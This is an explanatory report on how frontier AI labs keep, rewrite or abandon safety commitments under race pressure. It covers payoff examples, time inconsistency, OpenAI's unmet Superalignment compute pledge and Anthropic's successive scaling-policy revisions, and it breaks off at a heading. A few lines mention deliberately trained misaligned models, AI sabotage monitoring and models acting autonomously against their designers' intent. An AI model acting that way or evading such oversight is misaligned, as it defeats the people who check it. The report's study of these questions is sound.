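# How AI Companies Keep or Abandon Long-Term Commitments Under Pressure to Move Fast

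## Why speed works against the promises AI companies make

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which the industry calls frontier models. The best known are OpenAI, which launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory makes the Gemini models. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also develop large models. All of them have made commitments, meaning public statements that they will or will not do something, whether or not a law backs them. Many of these commitments take time to keep. For example, a company may promise to test a model before releasing it, or to hold back a model that turns out to be too dangerous.

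AI companies are under pressure to move fast because they compete for customers, investment and staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that a firm that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less careful one. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's finance chief met major investors to calm their worries after revenue growth slowed, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two companies, estimated Anthropic's revenue at a yearly rate of $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, and valued each company at roughly $1.2 trillion. Staff are also scarce, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes pay packages that keep growing.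 Being first helps because the company with the best model finds it easier to win customers, money and recruits.

Four kinds of practice are at stake when time gets this expensive: written rules, internal review, mentorship and long-horizon research.

The most important written rules are safety frameworks, in which a company publishes which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which the company has committed to stronger protection. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model reaches "High"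 if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards (filters, access limits, monitoring, protection against theft) in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards while still in development. Outsiders learn the test results mainly from the model card, also called a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and known risks that the company normally publishes at release.

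In an internal review, staff assess a finished model before its launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject.

Mentorship takes experienced researchers' time, and the newcomer they train may later leave for a rival. Long-horizon research competes with other work for computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) says that a lab can use its chips to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, and that whatever goes to one use is lost to the other two. In all four practices, the company gives something up now and benefits later, if at all.

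### Two labs and a test

Suppose two labs are each about to release a model, and each can either test it thoroughly or skip the testing and launch early. The table gives one lab's earnings, in made-up units, for each combination of choices.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | 10 | 4 |
| Lab skips | 12 | 6 |

Suppose two rival labs each choose whether to test or skip testing. If the rival tests, a lab earns 10 by testing and 12 by skipping. If the rival skips, the lab earns 4 by testing and 6 by skipping. Skipping earns 2 more whatever the rival does, so both labs skip and earn 6 each, when they could have earned 10 each by testing. This is a collective action problem, in which every member of a group does what is best for itself and the whole group ends up worse off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same outcome among real companies, all of which invest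 less in safety than they would like while their relative positions barely change. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game with the same structure, in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice earns more in every round, and the harm comes only later, from accumulated risk.

The better choice changes if both labs have promised to test and breaking the promise lowers a lab's payoff by 3, through fines, lost trust or departing staff. Skipping then yields 9 if the rival tests, compared with 10 for testing, and 3 if the rival skips, compared with 4 for testing. Testing is now better in both cases. The numbers are illustrative, but the same result follows from any penalty larger than the 2 that a lab gains by skipping.

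Getting both labs to accept the penalty is difficult because each wants the other to be bound but would rather stay free itself. If only one lab binds itself, it will test while its rival skips testing, and it will earn 4, less than the 6 it would have earned if neither had made a promise. If its rival has already bound itself, a lab that stays free can skip testing and earn 12.

One response is the competitor clause, a provision that makes a company's safety duty depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI added one in April 2025 that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces fuller wording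 that also requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the other developer, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". In early 2026, Anthropic similarly replaced its pledge to pause with a promise to delay, which lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Clauses like these spare a company the payoff of 4, but they give the least careful serious competitor some influence over everyone else's precautions.

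Gan used a model to estimate how much a one-sided promise achieves. It covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway, and risk falls much less than under the common rule. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used it as an input, so neither figure is a forecast, and the comparison between one lab's restraint and a common rule is more useful.

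### When the author of a rule can rewrite it

Promises can also fail without a rival. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to build houses there announces that it will not pay for dams. People expect the government to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the government puts up the dams. Refusing to pay for dams was the best policy before the houses were built, but not afterwards. Economists call this time inconsistency.

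Kydland and Prescott showed that policymakers who always choose what is best from here on can do worse than policymakers who must follow a rule, even if they weigh the whole future correctly at every step. By the second step, people have already acted on what they expected, and the policymaker treats those actions as settled. The calculation therefore leaves out how the later policy affected earlier behavior through expectations. The reason these policymakers do worse "is not that they are stupid or evil". The work contributed to Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* traces its influence on monetary policy, bank regulation and taxation.

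An AI company can find itself in the same position as the government. While its models are far below a dangerous threshold, a promise to stop there requires little of the company and brings immediate rewards: cautious researchers take jobs there, customers feel reassured, and lawmakers see less need to step in. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company has already collected most of those rewards, but it still has to stop. If the company wrote the rule, it can also amend it. In the two-lab example, a lab that changes its promise before skipping the test avoids the penalty of 3 for breaking it, so its choice is again between 10 and 12.

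Companies often rewrite their frameworks, and mostly in ways that weaken or remove commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230, or 75%, were weakened, removed or moved to another document. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one research threshold partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, and later dropped the number. The 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not mean that the frameworks as a whole shrank by three quarters. Zhu also compared each revision with the company's own account of it. Someone who read only that account could not fully identify 64% of the material changes, and weakenings were missed more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked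 it independently. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, and some of the weaker rules may be better rules. But the figures show that companies freely edit their own commitments.

### What can hold a promise in place

The easiest way to punish a company for breaking a promise is through its reputation. Customers, employees and journalists can do this only if they notice the broken promise, and Zhu's figures suggest that they often would not. Reputation also matters less when every rival loosens its rules at about the same time, because disappointed customers have no better company to switch to.

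A company can instead hand the decision to someone who does not gain from the launch, much as governments let independent central banks set interest rates. Kydland and Prescott proposed a related idea, in which Congress would legislate economic rules that took effect only after two years, too late to serve immediate needs. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a weaker arrangement because the leadership can overrule it, although a board committee oversees the decisions. Anyone given this power has to be hard to dismiss, or the company can take the decision back by replacing them.

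Law can help with both problems because it creates a penalty that the company cannot change and that also applies to its rivals. But Bengio and colleagues point out that major legislation takes years, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. Companies can also influence whether a law passes. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, blames them for the race itself. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, from March 2026, he argues that they stalled broad regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

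Rivals can also agree among themselves. In the two-lab example, an agreement that binds both or neither moves them from 6 to 10. Each company still has to trust that the others are keeping to the agreement, which raises the question of how much competitors should know about one another.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, then picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety always means less speed. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1,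 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The paper solves for the equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team at safety level *s* reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, where *µ* measures how much skill counts relative to corner-cutting. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than losing, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more enmity or more teams, and rises with a higher *µ*.

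In the other two cases, the teams have some information. When teams know only their own capability, a weak team sees that it can win only by gambling, so it cuts its precautions. When everyone knows everything, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. Suppose *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. To catch up, the runner-up must be 0.3 less safe than the leader. If the leader's safety level is 0.3, the runner-up would have to drop to zero, which guarantees a disaster, so it gives up. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it. The leader therefore settles at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Even a very capable leader takes large risks in a close race, because it can see how close the race is.

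With *µ* = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the other two conditions. Full openness is sometimes more dangerous than private knowledge, in which each team knows only its own capability, but it can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk under private knowledge when skill matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be a low-skill team that took big risks.

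All of this rests on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, only the winner's precautions matter, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and each team chooses its level of safety only once. Real companies release a new model every few months and can react to what the others did last time.

That difference can reverse the finding about information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge grows at its own steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never slows down. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint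 can be an equilibrium. Both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. Restraint lasts only because a firm caught speeding would set off a race. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and past a certain delay restraint in this range collapses.

Information therefore does harm in a single short race, where a team can use it to judge how much risk it needs to take, but helps in a long contest because rivals can use it to catch cheating. The AI industry looks more like the long contest. The delay that worries Fudenberg and Koh is also real, since according to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies already have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

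### When caution pays and rules mislead

The main objection to the pessimistic two-lab calculation is that it assumes nobody rewards testing. If customers paid 3 more for a thoroughly tested model, a lab would earn 13 by testing against a rival that tests and 7 against one that skips. Testing would then earn more than skipping whatever the rival did, even without a promise. There is some evidence of such demand. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Axios reported that within days its app was at the top of Apple's download charts. But the episode also supports the pessimistic view, because the department stopped using Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

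A few days of downloads after a public quarrel are weak evidence that buyers will pay for careful testing. Buyers mostly cannot see that testing, so they depend on model cards that the seller writes or on outside groups that grade companies on safety. Some of the people a dangerous model would hurt are not customers.

The other half of the objection is that a company can faithfully keep a rule that is wrong. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that whoever sets a limit on AI development has to do so before knowing how productive safety research will be, and a limit that suits one level of productivity may be badly wrong for another. In Gan's model, slower development usually lowers the danger because safety knowledge has time to build up. But if the danger comes from having a powerful system in use at all, rather than from the jump to a stronger one, slowing down can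 add risk. Bengio and colleagues also warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

A company that revises its safety framework may be correcting a mistake or avoiding a burden, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious, and hard to change "in all but emergency situations". A frontier developer can easily describe a rival's release of a stronger model as an emergency. At most companies, the executives who would make that judgment also answer to investors for any delay.

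## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for long-term safety research

A company that cuts long-term research may notice no harm for years, so it always has a reason to give the chips to more urgent work. In July 2023, OpenAI tried to guard against this by promising a fixed amount of computing power, or compute, to one long-term problem.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, called Superalignment, to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI aligned its models partly by training them on people's judgments of their answers. It expected this method to fail with a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than humans, because people could not reliably judge its work. The team would look for a method that still worked. Its leaders would be Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its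 head of alignment.

The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run it on a vast scale. Other AI models would help people grade work that was too hard to grade alone. The team would automate the search for bad behavior and for problems inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical challenges in four years, by July 2027, with evidence good enough to convince other researchers.

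Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The announcement was also a recruiting notice that urged machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch fields. The promise was open to time inconsistency because it could attract recruits at once, but OpenAI would have to give up computing power only later, each time it divided up its chips.

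### What the wording allowed

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "To date" limits the promise to a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, though people often shorten it to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The second amount is much larger if capacity grows quickly.

Suppose OpenAI's total capacity is 1 unit in the first year and triples every year after that, a growth rate chosen for illustration. The table compares a team that has 0.2 units every year with one that gets a fifth of the company's total each year.

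| Year | Total capacity | Fixed amount | Fixed amount as share of total | A fifth of that year's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 6.7% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.2 | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 27 | 0.2 | 0.7% | 5.4 |
| All four | 40 | 0.8 | 2% | 8 |

With the fixed amount, the team receives 0.8 of 40 units over the four years, or 2%. With a fifth of each year's capacity, it would receive ten times as much.

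Even the fixed amount was open to interpretation. In a Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quoted a source who said the team never learned how the company would calculate it. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. In the example, 5% a year comes to 0.2 units in total, which is 0.5% of everything OpenAI has over the period. Leaving most of the compute to the fourth year could give the same total, but OpenAI would have to provide very little before July 2026.

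The announcement also didn't make clear which teams would receive the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its main basic research bet, and said it expected many other teams to contribute. OpenAI could have counted the compute those teams used for alignment toward the 20%, so a small compute budget for the Superalignment team did not by itself prove that the company had broken its promise.

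### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got the promised compute, or anything close to 20% even of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's chips came out of OpenAI's ordinary research budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and the sources said chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

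The team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, and on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation.

That figure is not comparable to the 2% in the table, because the 2% is an average over four years of rapid growth and Superalignment lasted ten months. In the first year of the example, the fixed amount is still 20% of capacity. Of the schedules that Kahn's source listed, only the one that delayed most of the compute until the fourth year would make 1% or 2% enough at that stage. The careful wording therefore explains little of the shortfall, unless OpenAI had that schedule in mind and never told the team.

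The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to get chips for it. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. In both accounts, the team had to keep arguing for compute that OpenAI had publicly promised.

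The Superalignment team published research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. All of this rests on testimony, since OpenAI has published no record of how it divided its chips. The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their shares in OpenAI under exit agreements that penalized criticism. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

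### The resignations and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), he said he was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas. He did not present his departure as a protest.

Leike posted only "I resigned" on May 15 and explained his reasons two days later. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". At OpenAI, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder and harder to do. This is the only account of the shortage from 2024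 by a named source, and that source ran the team. Leike gave no figures and did not mention the 20%, at least in the passages that Kahn quoted. He ended by telling the colleagues he was leaving that he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed (Goldman, 2024).

OpenAI disbanded the team that week and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They wanted rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones, although Superalignment's plan had also consisted mostly of experiments on existing models. The bigger difference was that testing the next model helps OpenAI release it, whereas research on superintelligence might not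 help with any release for years.

OpenAI had a case for ending the separate team. It said these researchers were better placed within its main research arm, and Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the argument seriously while granting that critics had good reason for skepticism. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people building a model can study it early and may be able to change how it is built. But once they share projects and chips with everyone else, they are harder to count, and nobody outside the company can tell how much compute goes to alignment. Even insiders may find it hard to tell.

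Many of them left anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, estimated in an August interview with Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had gone. John Schulman, another of the company's cofounders, was among those who left.

### The teams that followed

Two later teams sometimes appear in accounts of OpenAI as Superalignment's successors, but neither took over its technical research.

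OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for more capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, saying that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI then broke up the team. Quartz reported that the team's economic researchers would move under OpenAI's chief economist and the others would join various teams.

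OpenAI started its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor, but it had about seven members and a different job. According to Data Phoenix, it explained OpenAI's mission to staff and the public and helped check that the company's internal operations matched it. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, after about 16 months, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The staff moved to other teams, and Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist". He had left the company by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

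None of the three teams lasted two years, and each broke up around the time its leader left or changed jobs. OpenAI reassigned people each time, so some of the work could continue. But each breakup removed a group whose leader could complain when it ran short of resources.

### Who does the work in late 2026

Alignment teams within OpenAI's research organization now do its long-term safety research. In July 2026 the company moved its other safety teams into the same organization. Mia Glaese, head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left. Saachi Jain became Heidecke's interim replacement, reporting to Glaese. In a memo seen by WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them in shorter cycles.

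The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). This work matters for safety, but much of it concerns the dangers of models that already exist or soon will.

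OpenAI's Alignment Oversight team probably does the work closest to Superalignment's old subject. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* says that the team combines "longer-horizon research with hands-on deployment". The team studies how people could supervise and correct increasingly intelligent systems, and it also builds oversight tools that OpenAI uses now, such as systems that review code written by AI. Another OpenAI advertisement seeks researchers to study how alignment changes as models get more compute and data. So OpenAI has not dropped the questions of 2023. But when the same researchers also run tools for current products, that more urgent work can crowd out long-term research without anyone deciding to cut it.

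OpenAI has given no figure for the compute these researchers get. When the company slowed some of its training in August 2026, Altman said in an interview quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that it had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. He did not say how much, or how it was split. The only percentage from that month is for monitoring, which added about 20% to compute costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That figure is unrelated to the 20% promised for research in 2023.

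OpenAI also granted $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In announcing the grant, OpenAI noted that some alignment research depends on frontier models and large amounts of compute, which independent researchers often lack. The grant therefore cannot replace the kind of work for which OpenAI originally promised computing power.

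### A company with nothing to sell

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever tried another way of protecting long-term work. He cofounded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which planned to sell no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. With no customers to serve or launches to prepare, SSI would not need to reserve a share of its compute for alignment research, which at OpenAI had competed for chips with a popular chatbot.

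SSI's promise is also easier to check than OpenAI's, because outsiders can see whether a company is selling something. But SSI wants to build a superintelligence as well as make it safe, and a ban on products does not determine how much compute goes to each. Its safety researchers could still have to compete for chips with colleagues who are trying to make the model more powerful. A company without revenue also depends on investors, who may lose patience or worry that a rival will build superintelligence first.

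SSI's leaders can change the plan, and Sutskever has said they might. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw merit in staying out of the daily market competition. But he said SSI could release something earlier because superintelligence might take a long time and because there was value in having powerful AI out in the world. SSI was still active in 2026, when its staff joined employees of other labs in asking the US government to help pace AI progress, according to Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark's newsletter. It is unconfirmed whether SSI still sells nothing at the end of 2026.

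### Making a resource promise checkable

OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but it never published that total, so nobody outside the company could have confirmed that it was keeping the promise, even if it was. A company that doesn't want rivals to know its total capacity could instead promise a fixed amount of computing work, which would reveal only what the safety researchers get. The amount should account for the quality of the chips, because a fifth of the chips provides much less than a fifth of the computing power if they are the company's oldest.

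A quarterly schedule would have exposed the problem sooner. OpenAI already set its research budgets by the quarter, so it could have promised a set amount of computing power for each quarter. In the example above, 0.2 units a year is 0.05 units a quarter. Anyone with access to the figures could have seen a shortfall by the end of September 2023, almost eight months before Kahn's sources described one.

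OpenAI also should have made an executive who controlled the chips responsible for delivering the 20%. Sutskever and Leike were responsible for the research, but other executives allocated the chips. If one of those executives had been responsible for the 20%, that person would have had to answer for the refusals. Better still, the company could have let the team use its share without asking. Managers who wanted the chips back would then have had to take them away openly, which is harder than turning down a request.

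Published accounts would let outsiders follow all this, but someone independent would have to check them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI could ask one of them to check the compute records as well and publish only whether the researchers had received their share.

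Such an auditor would first need a definition of long-term safety research. Alignment Oversight shows why this is difficult, since the same team does research and builds tools for current use. With a loose definition, OpenAI could meet a 20% target by relabeling work it would have done anyway. A strict definition might push researchers to stick with a plan that no longer made sense, and OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that it expected their priorities to "evolve substantially".

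A fixed share can also be too large. If alignment researchers ran out of good experiments, reserving a fifth of the chips for them would be wasteful. Superalignment's members said they had the opposite problem, asking for compute and not getting it. But a company could allow for a surplus by letting researchers return chips they did not need, and by announcing any cut to the promised amount before making it. Under such a rule, OpenAI's leaders could still have cut Superalignment's share, but they would have had to say so while Sutskever and Leike were still there to object.

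## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its withdrawal

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to stop developing more capable models whenever it lacked the safeguards to handle them. This was a more demanding promise than OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in February 2026, but it announced the change and published its reasons, so outsiders can compare the old promise with the new one. They could not do this with OpenAI's pledge.

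### How the first version worked

The pledge was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which deals only with catastrophic risks. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said these risks could arise if people deliberately misused a model, for example to make biological weapons, or if a model caused destruction by acting on its own in ways its designers never intended.

Version 1 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little that a search engine didn't. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously at a low level. Each level required safeguards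 against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic did not yet define ASL-4 and above, but promised to define each level before it built models of the level below.

The company would test its models every three months, or sooner if their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards for that level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause both development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

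A footnote allowed one exception. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", in which a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defense. A rival company having a better product did not qualify. If Anthropic used the exception, it would consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible.

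### Nine versions in three years

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Safety levels, required safeguards, pledge to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Capability thresholds; tests every six months; broader competitor clause |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New weapons threshold; no more promise to define each level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrower security standard |
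| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No pledge to pause; Risk Reports and Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Anthropic's trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Narrower threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research |

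Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

With version 2.0, Anthropic also published a review of the policy's first year, in which it admitted four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced a test of autonomy without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around the required safety margin. Anthropic judged the danger minimal in every case. It responded to three of the four lapses partly by changing the rule. For instance, it extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. That reason is sensible and the lapses were small, but Anthropic was already changing its rules after failing to follow them.

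Version 2.0 widened the competitor clause too. The new footnote dropped the references to a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe, so an ordinary commercial rival could now trigger the exception. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if any other frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

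The May 2025 revision was the shortest and the most awkwardly timed. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it would protect at ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to keep out. The standard had already exempted highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 exempted all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and that a way around the model's filters was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. The argument fits the weapons risk that ASL-3 was meant to address. Still, Anthropic loosened the standard shortly before it had to meet it, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it would have met the original.

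The pledge remained in place throughout. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.0 split the policy into what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, what it will do only under certain competitive conditions, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

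Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections on models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. If a model could do the work of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. The company also promises to publish regular risk reports, maintain a public list of safety goals, protect employees who report violations, and not use contracts that stop staff from raising safety concerns.

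Anthropic's own plan for AI that automates AI research is to keep central records of all critical development work, have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage, and test its models' alignment systematically. The company says it cannot by itself guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

The conditional promises are in Appendix A. Most concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

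| What Anthropic must know | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those rivals' overall protection, and delay until it does |
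| There is strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic makes no promise to delay when a rival is close behind and careless, or when nobody can tell how careful the rival is, which is the situation that matters most in a race. A single such rival cancels the promise in the second row. In the two-lab example, Anthropic promises to test if its rival visibly tests, which means giving up the 12 it could earn by skipping tests while the rival runs them. If the rival skips, Anthropic may skip too, in which case both earn 6. If both labs made this promise and each waited for strong evidence about the other, neither would have to test first.

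Most of Anthropic's former requirements for itself are now recommendations for all AI developers. Anthropic recommends that before using AI that automates AI research, a developer be able to argue strongly that no user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, could use it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should be able to make the same case about its own staff, including its chief executive, and the model should be unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic treats these standards as its "north star" and lobbies for them, but says it can't commit to meeting them alone.

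### What replaced the pause

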